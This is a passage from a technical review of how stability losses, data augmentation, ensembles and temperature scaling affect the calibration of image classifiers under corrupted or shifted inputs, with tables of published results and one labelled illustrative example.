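The calibration evidence for NoisyMix comes from a single appendix table, which covers ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings and other renditions. The last column below gives accuracy averaged over growing shares of the images, starting with those the network classifies most confidently. A high figure means that the network's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, that the network is accurate, or both.

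| | RMS calibration error | Accuracy | Average accuracy as it answers more pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 19.7% | 36.2% | 64.6% |
| Mixup | 17.5% | 39.6% | 68.6% |
| AugMix | 14.5% | 41.0% | 70.1% |
| Adversarial training | 8.9% | 38.9% | 68.8% |
| Manifold Mixup | 5.0% | 39.7% | 68.7% |
| NoisyMix | 3.9% | 45.7% | 74.8% |

NoisyMix reduces calibration error the most, by 15.8 points, but Manifold Mixup reduces it by 14.7 points without a stability loss or AugMix images. Compared with Manifold Mixup, NoisyMix mainly improves accuracy.

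Manifold Mixup seems to have improved calibration mostly by lowering confidence. Its average confidence is at most 45%, the sum of its accuracy and its RMS calibration error. If the ordinary network is overconfident by nearly its full RMS error, its average confidence is about 55%. Manifold Mixup would then have lowered average confidence by at least ten points while raising accuracy by only 3.5.

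Erichson and colleagues explain the NoisyMix result differently. They hypothesize that large networks learn features so specific to their training data that calibration suffers, and they believe NoisyMix suppresses these features. They report no test of this explanation, and the results in the table are also consistent with a general fall in confidence.

Calibration results on ImageNet-R are also hard to generalise to small perturbations. A painting of a fox differs from a photograph far more than a slightly altered photograph does, and a network calibrated on one kind of image can be miscalibrated on the other. The paper does not report calibration error on clean ImageNet pictures or on ImageNet-C. NoisyMix trains on blended labels, so its low calibration error on ImageNet-R may come with underconfidence on clean pictures.

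The ImageNet comparison uses publicly available networks, and networks trained with the same method can give very different results. For instance, the mixup network in the PixMix study had a calibration error of 44.6% on ImageNet-R, compared with 17.5% in this comparison. Much of that gap probably comes from how each group trained its network. A one-point difference between NoisyMix and Manifold Mixup is therefore weak evidence about the methods.

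The 2022 preprint claimed in its abstract that NoisyMix gives "well-calibrated estimates of class membership probabilities". The abstract of the published 2024 version omits this claim, but the main text and conclusion still make it, and the table remains in the appendix.

### DiGN combined with AugMix

NoisyMix has one stability loss and puts its noise in the label loss. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis instead added AugMix's stability loss to their own:

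L₀(x) + λ₁ · average KL(p(x)‖p(x + δ)) + λ₂ · JS(p(x), p(x′), p(x″))

Here δ is Gaussian noise, and x′ and x″ are AugMix copies. With two noisy copies, each training picture needs five forward passes.

The table gives the RMS calibration error of AugMix alone, followed by the error of the combination. The noise column excludes Gaussian noise.

| AugMix → AugMix with DiGN | Clean | Noise | All corruptions |
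|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1.5% → 2.2% | not reported | 3.1% → 1.0% |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet-18 | 1.9% → 2.0% | 8.7% → 3.4% | 5.1% → 3.6% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 3.3% → 4.8% | 6.6% → 2.5% | 2.5% → 2.6% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 2.8% → 2.8% | not reported | 9.8% → 2.7% |
| CIFAR-100, wide ResNet-18 | 3.6% → 3.3% | 20.8% → 8.9% | 10.1% → 4.6% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 4.6% → 9.4% | 7.8% → 5.6% | 2.7% → 5.5% |

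The combination improved calibration on noisy images in every reported case. It also raised every network's accuracy over all corruptions by 1.4 to 3.7 points. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, calibration error over all corruptions fell from 15.3% to 4.7%, although AugMix's figure varied by more than six points between training runs.

DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-100 is the exception. Its calibration error roughly doubled on clean images and over all corruptions, even though its accuracy on corrupted images rose from 63.2% to 66.6%.

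The calibration errors suggest that the combined network is underconfident. An overconfident network should have a larger error on corrupted pictures than on clean ones, but the combined network's error is 5.5% on corrupted pictures and 9.4% on clean ones. AugMix alone shows the same pattern with smaller errors, 2.7% and 4.6%. The likely explanation is that AugMix had already made the network slightly underconfident on clean pictures, and the extra stability loss lowered its confidence further while its accuracy on corrupted pictures rose.

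### Why lowering confidence twice can overshoot

Two methods that each improve calibration alone can give worse calibration together than either does alone. Suppose a network is right 80% of the time with an average confidence of 88%, and each method alone lowers its confidence by 6 points, cutting its overconfidence from 8 points to 2. If their effects add up, using both lowers confidence to 76%, and the network is 4 points underconfident. If the combination also raises accuracy to 82%, the underconfidence grows to 6 points.

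The best evidence for this comes from ensembles, which average the class probabilities of several networks. Suppose four networks choose between fox and dog, each with 90% confidence, and three predict "fox" and one predicts "dog". The average probability of "fox" is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1)/4, or 70%. An ensemble's confidence cannot exceed the average confidence of its members, and it is lower whenever they predict different classes. Averaging therefore corrects overconfidence in the members, but if they are already underconfident, the ensemble is even more so.

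*Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* tested this with a large Wide ResNet and three kinds of ensemble: independently trained networks, networks that share most of their weights (BatchEnsemble), and one network that switches off random units during prediction. Mixup raised the accuracy of all three on clean images but worsened their calibration. The table gives ECE for ensembles of four independently trained networks.

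| ECE | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble alone | 0.8% | 2.1% | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| With mixup | 6.2% | 9.4% | 8.0% | 8.9% |
| With AugMix | 0.6% | 5.1% | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| With AugMix and mixup | 2.7% | 6.9% | 4.3% | 7.6% |

Mixup multiplies the ensemble's calibration error by almost eight on clean CIFAR-10 but reduces it on corrupted images, where low starting confidence is an advantage. In all four columns, adding mixup to AugMix slightly raises accuracy but worsens calibration.

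The study attributes the miscalibration to the soft labels. Training on them lowers each network's confidence even on pictures with an obvious class, and the ensemble lowers it further wherever the networks disagree. Label smoothing had the same effect in the CIFAR-10 experiments, especially when it moved 20% or more of the probability away from the correct class. AugMix doesn't change the labels, so by this explanation it should avoid the problem, and the study concludes that it can be combined with ensembles without calibration problems.

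Its figures only partly support that conclusion. With independently trained networks, AugMix raised ECE on clean CIFAR-100 from 2.1% to 5.1%. The plots showing no underconfidence with AugMix appear alongside the BatchEnsemble results, where AugMix barely changed ECE on CIFAR-100 (2.8% without it, 3.0% with it). The study doesn't report whether the 5.1% error reflects overconfidence or underconfidence, but underconfidence is likely, since ensembles lower confidence and usually raise accuracy. Soft labels can't be the cause here. AugMix's stability loss also lowers confidence, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the augmented images.

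The problem was much smaller on ImageNet. Adding mixup to a BatchEnsemble of ResNet-50 networks raised ECE from 2.0% to only 2.1%.

### Applying a method only where it is needed

One remedy is to check during training whether the network is still overconfident. Confidence-adjusted mixup (CAMixup), from the same ensemble study, compares accuracy with confidence for each class on 2,500 held-out images after every pass through the training data. In the next pass, it applies mixup only to classes on which the network is overconfident. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, it used mixup for cats and dogs in more than 80% of the passes, and for cars and ships in fewer than 10%.

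For BatchEnsemble on clean CIFAR-10, ECE was 1.8% without mixup, 6.4% with ordinary mixup and 1.2% with CAMixup, which had almost the same accuracy as ordinary mixup. On CIFAR-100, ECE was 2.8% without mixup, 9.7% with ordinary mixup and 2.3% with CAMixup. On corrupted images, CAMixup kept nearly all of mixup's calibration benefit.

CAMixup worked less well with ensembles of independently trained networks. Their ECE on clean CIFAR-100 was 5.2% with CAMixup, compared with 9.4% with ordinary mixup and 2.1% without mixup. AugMix alone gave better calibration than AugMix with CAMixup in three of the four tests. In the fourth, CIFAR-100-C, adding CAMixup reduced ECE from 6.7% to 5.9%.

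Stacking doesn't always harm calibration. *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration* (2020) trains each network in an ensemble with a different augmentation and mixes in some unaltered images to protect calibration on ordinary inputs. It reports better calibration and accuracy on ordinary and shifted data.

Ferianc and colleagues used tuning to choose which kinds of noise to combine. Their program can add noise to the inputs, labels, hidden features, weights or gradients. Each kind has its own strength and its own probability of being applied to a given training batch. A search can drop a kind that conflicts with the others by setting its probability to zero. They found that combinations can work well, but that optimising accuracy and calibration at the same time is difficult.

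## Setting the weight, spotting failure and correcting the probabilities

Every stability loss has at least two settings, the stability weight and the perturbation strength, and both affect the network's confidence as well as its accuracy. Published values rarely transfer, so practitioners have to tune both on their own data.

### Why published weights can't be compared

Published stability weights range from 0.01 in the original experiments by Zheng and colleagues to 12 in AugMix, but they aren't directly comparable because the two methods use different distances. Khazem, for example, puts a weight of 0.5 on the KL divergence from clean to perturbed. For the earlier pair of fox predictions (90% on the clean picture, 60% on the noisy copy), this adds 0.11 to the loss. A weight of 12 on the two-way Jensen-Shannon divergence adds 0.77, so a weight 24 times as large gives a penalty only about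 7 times as large.

The size of the perturbation matters as much as the weight. For small Gaussian noise, the stability loss grows with σ², so doubling σ has about the same effect as quadrupling the weight.

Coding conventions also change the size of the loss. *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (Horowitz and Gal, 2026) uses base-2 logarithms in its Jensen-Shannon loss, which makes it 1.44 times as large as with natural logarithms. Some programs average the loss over the classes as well as over the pictures, which divides it by 100 on a dataset with 100 classes.

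The ratio of the two losses transfers more easily between methods. Dong and colleagues weight their own calibration loss by the label loss divided by the calibration loss, so that both terms contribute equally. For the fox pair, where the label loss on the clean picture is 0.105, this rule gives a weight of about 0.46 for the KL divergence and 1.6 for the two-way Jensen-Shannon divergence. These weights are only starting points for a search. It is also safer to calculate the ratio once, on held-out pictures, because the label loss on the training pictures can fall almost to zero, which would reduce the weight as well.

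### Finding the settings

A search can start from a network that is already trained, which is much cheaper than training a new one for every setting:

1. Set aside some clean pictures from the training set and make perturbed copies of them at several strengths. Include some kinds of perturbation that the stability loss will not use.
2. Choose the perturbation strength. Increase it until a person starts to misjudge some of the copies, then go back a step and draw strengths at random up to that limit.
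3. Fine-tune several copies of the network for the same number of epochs, with weights of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3 times the starting value. Keep any data augmentation the same in every run. The run at zero then shows what extra training and augmentation achieve without the stability loss.
4. For each weight, plot accuracy and the signed gap (confidence minus accuracy) on the clean pictures and at each perturbation strength.
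5. Train the best one or two settings from the beginning, with several random seeds, because a stability loss added late may not correct a very confident network.

In step 2, the distance between two pictures in pixel values is a poor guide to strength. When Kalita and Singh tested networks with fixed pretrained features on CIFAR-10, mild JPEG compression changed the pictures half as much as a 10% increase in brightness, but it flipped 21.7% of predictions, compared with 2.8% for brightness. On their small retinal scans, a rotation of two degrees changed no pixels at all, so a stability loss built on that rotation would always be zero.

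The table shows what a search might look like, with invented numbers.

| Weight (multiple of starting value) | Clean accuracy | Clean gap | Perturbed accuracy | Perturbed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | +4 | 70% | +18 |
| 0.1 | 92% | +3 | 76% | +11 |
| 0.3 | 92% | +1 | 80% | +6 |
| 1 | 91% | −4 | 81% | +1 |
| 3 | 86% | −15 | 78% | −9 |

A weight of 3 is too high, since accuracy falls on both sets. The choice between 0.3 and 1 depends on the pictures the network will receive in use. At 0.3 the network is almost calibrated on clean pictures and 6 points overconfident on perturbed ones. At 1 it is almost calibrated on perturbed pictures and 4 points underconfident on clean ones.

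No weight in the table closes both gaps, as expected. If a network has the same average confidence on two sets of pictures but different accuracy, the sizes of its gaps must add up to at least the difference in accuracy. Horowitz and Gal prove a version of this for pairs of similar pictures.

If the weight has to be chosen using a single number, log loss on held-out pictures is a better choice than ECE. Horowitz and Gal select their weight this way because strong smoothing can lower ECE while damaging accuracy. Their loss penalises differences between the predictions for training pictures that the network represents similarly, rather than between those for a picture and its perturbed copy, but stability training carries the same risk. Log loss can favour a weight with a somewhat higher ECE, so the plot of signed gaps is still needed.

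Another option is to adjust the stability weight automatically during training. In *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking*, Ni, Zhao and colleagues (2025) retrain a network's last layers while randomly switching off some of the connections in those layers. After each epoch, they compare average confidence with accuracy and change the share of connections they keep. The same feedback could raise a stability weight when the network is overconfident and lower it when it is underconfident. Ni and colleagues use training accuracy, scaled down by a fixed factor to allow for overfitting. Using held-out accuracy instead would avoid having to guess that factor.

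### Failures and their signs

| Failure | Sign in the measurements | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|
| Underconfidence on clean pictures | Negative signed gap, with accuracy intact | A lower weight |
| Overconfidence at strong perturbations | Signed gap rises with severity | Stronger copies in training, or softer labels for them |
| Stable but wrong predictions | Low stability loss and low accuracy, often in a few classes | A check of the class frequencies |
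| Outputs drifting towards uniform | Confidence near 1/K and log loss near ln K, for K classes | A much lower weight |
| Copies with a different true label | Low confidence between particular pairs of classes | A narrower range of transformations |
| Gains only on the training perturbations | Signed gap shrinks for those kinds and not for others | A wider mix of perturbations |

Setting the weight too high is expected to make the model underconfident on clean pictures, because the stability loss penalizes confidence. Worst-case methods such as TRADES are especially prone to this. Underconfidence is the easiest failure to repair, because the predicted classes are still right.

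Networks can be severely overconfident under strong perturbations. Kalita and Singh found that confidence exceeded accuracy by an average of 38 points across 14 publicly released CIFAR-10 networks on the four noise corruptions of CIFAR-10-C.

Drift towards uniform outputs is dangerous because it brings the stability loss close to zero. If accuracy has also collapsed, ECE falls close to zero too. With ten classes, the signs are a confidence near 10% and a log loss near 2.30. Kalita and Singh produced a milder case by training a network's last layer for only 50 steps. The network classified 79% of pictures correctly, with an average confidence of 26%. Its consistency score under perturbation was 0.945, within the range of their normal networks, and only comparing confidence with accuracy exposed the problem.

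#### Stable but wrong

A stability loss can remove errors that differ between a picture and its copy, but not errors they share. Suppose a network is 10 points overconfident on a picture and 2 points overconfident on its copy, and both have the same true chance of being classified correctly. If training moves both predictions to their midpoint, each is 6 points overconfident. The larger error has shrunk, but the average is still 6 points. Horowitz and Gal derive the general condition for their pairs of similar pictures and note that systematic overconfidence is an error such pictures share.

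Class frequencies are worth checking early. In the retinal scans that Kalita and Singh used, drusen (deposits under the retina) made up 8% of the training pictures but 25% of the test pictures. Averaged over 33 training runs, the networks recognised only 14% of the drusen cases. The researchers corrected for this by adding a constant to each class's raw score:

new score = old score + ln(frequency in use / frequency in training)

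This adds 1.14 to the score for drusen and subtracts 0.64 from the score for a normal retina, the class that made up 47% of the training pictures. The networks then recognised 53% of the drusen cases. The correction requires knowing how often each class occurs in use. When Kalita and Singh estimated these frequencies from unlabelled pictures, the gap between accuracy and stability narrowed by 4 points instead of 10.

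#### Copies with a different true label

If a transformation changes the correct label, the stability loss trains the network to confuse the two classes. Suppose a network reads the digits 6 and 9, and every perturbed copy is the digit turned upside down, so a 6 becomes a 9. With a KL loss from clean to perturbed and a weight of 1, the total loss is lowest when the network gives the correct class of each upright digit a probability of 60%, compared with 88% at a weight of 0.1. The network still reads every digit correctly, so accuracy doesn't reveal the fault. The sign is underconfidence between 6 and 9 while other digits are unaffected.

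Checking before training whether perturbations change the correct labels takes little effort. Kalita and Singh used a vision-language model, which can describe and classify pictures, to classify 360 perturbed pictures and 60 clean ones without access to their labels. It assigned all 420 to their original class. If its classifications are correct, these perturbations probably change fewer than 1% of labels overall. But the check covered only 20 pictures for each combination of perturbation and dataset, so it could have missed a problem confined to one combination.

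#### Gains that don't spread

Khazem reports CIFAR-10-C accuracy by type of corruption for a 50-layer network whose training copies contained noise and blur. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy rose by 2.7 points on noise, 2.3 on blur, 1.3 on digital corruptions and 0.8 on weather, so some of the benefit extended to corruptions unlike those in training. The sizes of these gains are uncertain because another table in the paper gives an overall gain of 3.6 points for the same kind of network, larger than the gain in any of the four categories. The breakdown covers only accuracy; a similar breakdown of the signed gap would show whether improvements in calibration extend as far.

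### Temperature scaling

When a network has the right predictions and the wrong confidence, temperature scaling is the usual repair. It divides all the raw scores by one number, the temperature T, before the softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A temperature T above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it, but the predicted class stays the same. To find T, a program tries different values on held-out pictures and keeps the one with the lowest log loss.

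Suppose stability training has produced a two-class network that is right on 92% of clean pictures but gives every prediction a confidence of 80%. A confidence of 80% means a score difference of ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.386, and 92% needs a difference of ln(0.92/0.08) = 2.442. The temperature is 1.386/2.442, or about 0.57. (With ten classes and the remaining probability spread evenly, it would be about 0.77.)

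Before temperature scaling, the same network is also 80% confident on noisy pictures and is right 80% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated there. Scaling raises its confidence to 92% on noisy pictures too, which makes it 12 points overconfident. The error has moved from the clean pictures to the noisy ones, because a single temperature cannot adjust the two differently when the network is equally confident on both.

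*When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) reports a similar result for chest X-rays. Two networks were underconfident on held-out scans from the same collection as their training data, and the fitted temperatures were between 0.75 and 0.82. On a second collection, these temperatures did not consistently improve ECE, and they raised confidence in wrong predictions. Some increase was inevitable because a temperature below 1 raises confidence in every prediction, but there was no consistent improvement in ECE to offset it.

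A temperature fitted on clean data usually corrects overconfident networks too little on perturbed data, as Ovadia and colleagues found. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested pretrained networks on satellite pictures with cloud cover. At severity level 3, the networks pretrained on such pictures had an average ECE of 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* reports that ordinary temperature scaling still helps in many cases on CIFAR-100-C but does much worse under severe corruption, especially noise.

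On clean pictures, by contrast, temperature scaling can provide most of the calibration benefit of stability training. Khazem measured the effects of both on a 50-layer network on CIFAR-100. The last row shows Khazem's full method, which combines a stability loss with a penalty on narrow score differences.

| | ECE before | ECE after | Log loss before | Log loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 24.6% | 3.4% | 2.46 | 1.39 |
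| Mixup | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.41 | 1.30 |
| AugMix | 5.8% | 2.8% | 1.38 | 1.28 |
| Khazem's method | 3.1% | 2.7% | 1.31 | 1.25 |

Temperature scaling shrinks the difference in ECE between ordinary training and Khazem's method from 21 points to less than one. Khazem's method still has a lower log loss, probably mostly because it is more accurate (69% against 63%). Horowitz and Gal found a similar pattern. Before temperature scaling, their method compared worst with its competitors on ECE. After scaling, it had the lowest log loss of all the training methods in seven of eight image and tabular tests. Anyone who plans to use temperature scaling should therefore compare stability weights after fitting a separate temperature for each one.

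### Which pictures to fit the temperature on

The result of the fit depends on the mix of pictures. These are the possibilities for the two-class network above.

| Pictures used for the fit | Temperature | Confidence | Clean gap | Noisy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.00 | 80% | −12 | 0 |
| Clean | 0.57 | 92% | 0 | +12 |
| Clean and noisy, in equal numbers | 0.76 | 86% | −6 | +6 |
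| Clean, plus one unrelated picture for every ten | 0.69 | 88% | −4 | +8 |

The most natural choice is to fit on the same mix of pictures that the network will receive in use. If a tenth of those pictures will be noisy, a tenth of the pictures used for the fit should be too. This calibrates the network on average, though it may still be underconfident on one kind of picture and overconfident on the other. Where confident mistakes do more harm than unnecessary caution, a larger share of perturbed pictures is safer. The perturbed pictures, like the data used to choose every other setting, must come from outside the test benchmark.

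The method in the last row can be used without knowing what perturbations will occur. The program adds pictures unrelated to the task and gives them a target of equal probability for every class. The figures in the table hold if the network is also 80% confident on these pictures. Adding them lowers the fitted confidence, which makes the probabilities slightly worse on clean pictures and better on noisy ones.

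### Training methods and later corrections compared

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) made the broadest recent comparison of these options in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*. They combined five training losses with ten corrections applied after training. They trained 420 networks on eight tasks, with images that included chest X-rays, mammograms, tissue slides, wildlife photographs and drawings. The test images differed from the training images in realistic ways, such as coming from a new scanner, hospital, location or population.

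The training losses in the study were ordinary cross-entropy, label smoothing, entropy regularisation (a reward for spreading probability over the classes), label smoothing combined with entropy regularisation, and focal loss, which gives less weight to pictures the network already classifies well. None was a stability loss, so the study can't show how stability training would rank.

When the probabilities were not corrected after training, label smoothing and entropy regularisation together worked best. For networks trained from scratch, the pair had the lowest ECE on shifted pictures in seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score in six. In two tasks with photographs, ECE was half that of ordinary training. Roschewitz and colleagues used the same strengths for every task, chosen by average calibration on unshifted pictures, because in practice nobody has the shifted pictures in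 advance. A stability weight also has to be chosen without shifted pictures.

After a correction, no training loss consistently beat ordinary cross-entropy. The choice of pictures for fitting the correction mattered more than the choice of correction. Adding unrelated photographs of textures, about 10% of the set, significantly improved calibration on shifted pictures. Once the researchers accounted for that, the corrections did not differ significantly from each other, and plain temperature scaling did at least as well as a more elaborate method designed for shifted data. Gains on shifted pictures often came with worse calibration on unshifted ones, as in the two-class example.

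The same conclusions held for foundation models, large networks pretrained on broad collections of pictures, which the researchers fine-tuned for each task. These models were better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, whichever correction they used. After a further experiment, the researchers attributed this advantage to pretraining rather than network size. Temperature scaling with unrelated pictures gave the best balance between shifted and unshifted data in six of the eight tasks. Without correction, label smoothing with entropy regularisation again gave the best calibration under shift in six of the eight tasks.

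In ensembles of three networks, correcting each network's probabilities before averaging gave better calibration on shifted pictures than correcting the average. Adding unrelated pictures to the data used to fit the correction often made calibration worse, perhaps because averaging had already lowered confidence.

This makes a foundation model, fine-tuned with an ordinary loss and given a well-fitted temperature, a demanding baseline for stability training. The comparison is indirect, however, because a scan from another hospital shows a different patient, whereas stability training prepares a network for altered versions of the same picture. A stability loss also often raises accuracy on perturbed pictures, which temperature scaling cannot do.

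### Reading confidence from perturbed copies

Perturbations can also measure a network's uncertainty, with no change to training. In *Consistency Calibration*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2024) perturb each input to a trained network many times and count the predictions. If 70 of 100 perturbed copies of a picture come out as "cat", the new confidence in "cat" is 70%. The method uses disagreement between copies to estimate uncertainty, whereas a stability loss trains the network to reduce that disagreement.

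In one example, a network classified a picture of a dog as a cat with 99.7% confidence. Temperature scaling lowered this to 90%. Using agreement among randomly cropped and flipped copies instead gave 69%, and adding slight colour changes to the copies gave 50%. Stronger colour changes reduced accuracy and sharply increased ECE, so the strength of the perturbation needs tuning here too.

Classifying 100 copies of every picture is slow, so Tao and colleagues' standard method is to classify each picture once, add random noise to its raw scores 1,000 times, and count how often each class has the highest score. They choose the noise strength using ECE on held-out pictures.

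| ECE on clean test pictures | No correction | Temperature scaling | Consistency calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 4.3% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 17.5% | 5.7% | 1.3% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 3.8% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| ImageNet, vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 5.6% | 3.6% | 1.7% |

These are good results, but log loss rose. Tao and colleagues attribute this to lower confidence in correct predictions. Counting may also contribute, because it can give the correct class a probability of exactly zero.

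Another weakness of the shortcut is that its result depends only on the raw scores for the original picture, as with temperature scaling, and not on the scores for perturbed pictures. In the two-class example, the score difference is the same for clean and noisy pictures, so any noise that raises the clean confidence to 92% raises the noisy confidence to 92% too. The table covers only clean pictures, so it doesn't test this weakness.

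The slower version, which uses real perturbed pictures, may work poorly with stability training, because a network trained to give the same answer for every copy shows little disagreement even when it is wrong. Agreement can be misleading even without stability training. One of Kalita and Singh's networks was right on 63% of the retinal scans but kept its prediction under 91% of the mild changes, so using that agreement as its confidence would make it 28 percentage points overconfident.

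### Matching groups instead of pairs

The expectation consistency loss of Dong and colleagues penalises departures from their condition for calibration to carry over to new inputs. Its name is similar to that of the stability loss, but it compares groups of pictures with similar confidence rather than a picture with its own copy.

Training uses labelled pictures from the original source and unlabelled pictures from the new setting. A second output layer estimates the true class probabilities for each picture. For every confidence group j, the program averages these estimates over the source pictures and over the new ones, and penalises the difference:

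loss = Σⱼ wⱼ · ‖source averageⱼ − new averageⱼ‖

Here wⱼ is the share of the new pictures that fall into group j. Suppose that, among predictions made at 80%, the estimated chance of being right averages 85% for clean pictures and 65% for noisy ones. The predicted-class version of the loss is then 0.20 for this group. Training can reduce it by moving the noisy pictures to a lower-confidence group, whereas a stability loss would keep the prediction for each noisy picture close to the prediction for its clean original.

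Dong and colleagues tested the method on three collections of digits, training on two and treating the third as the new setting. For a small network called LeNet-5, these were the results:

| ECE on the new collection | Ordinary training | Temperature scaling | Best competing method | Expectation consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 27.3% | 27.7% | 9.1% | 8.5% |
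| USPS (scanned postal digits) | 22.9% | 22.7% | 8.9% | 8.1% |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 61.9% | 61.3% | 23.7% | 21.5% |

Accuracy changed by less than two points in each case. The improvement over ordinary training is large, but the lead over the best competitor is small, and an error of 21.5% is still far too high for the probabilities to be useful. One likely cause is the second output layer, which learns from source labels alone. If its estimates are too high for the new pictures, the loss can be small while the network remains overconfident.

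The method also needs a sample of the new pictures before training ends, whereas a stability loss needs only a guess about how pictures might change. The method assumes that a given picture has the same class probabilities in both settings, which can be false when class frequencies change, as they did in the retinal scans.
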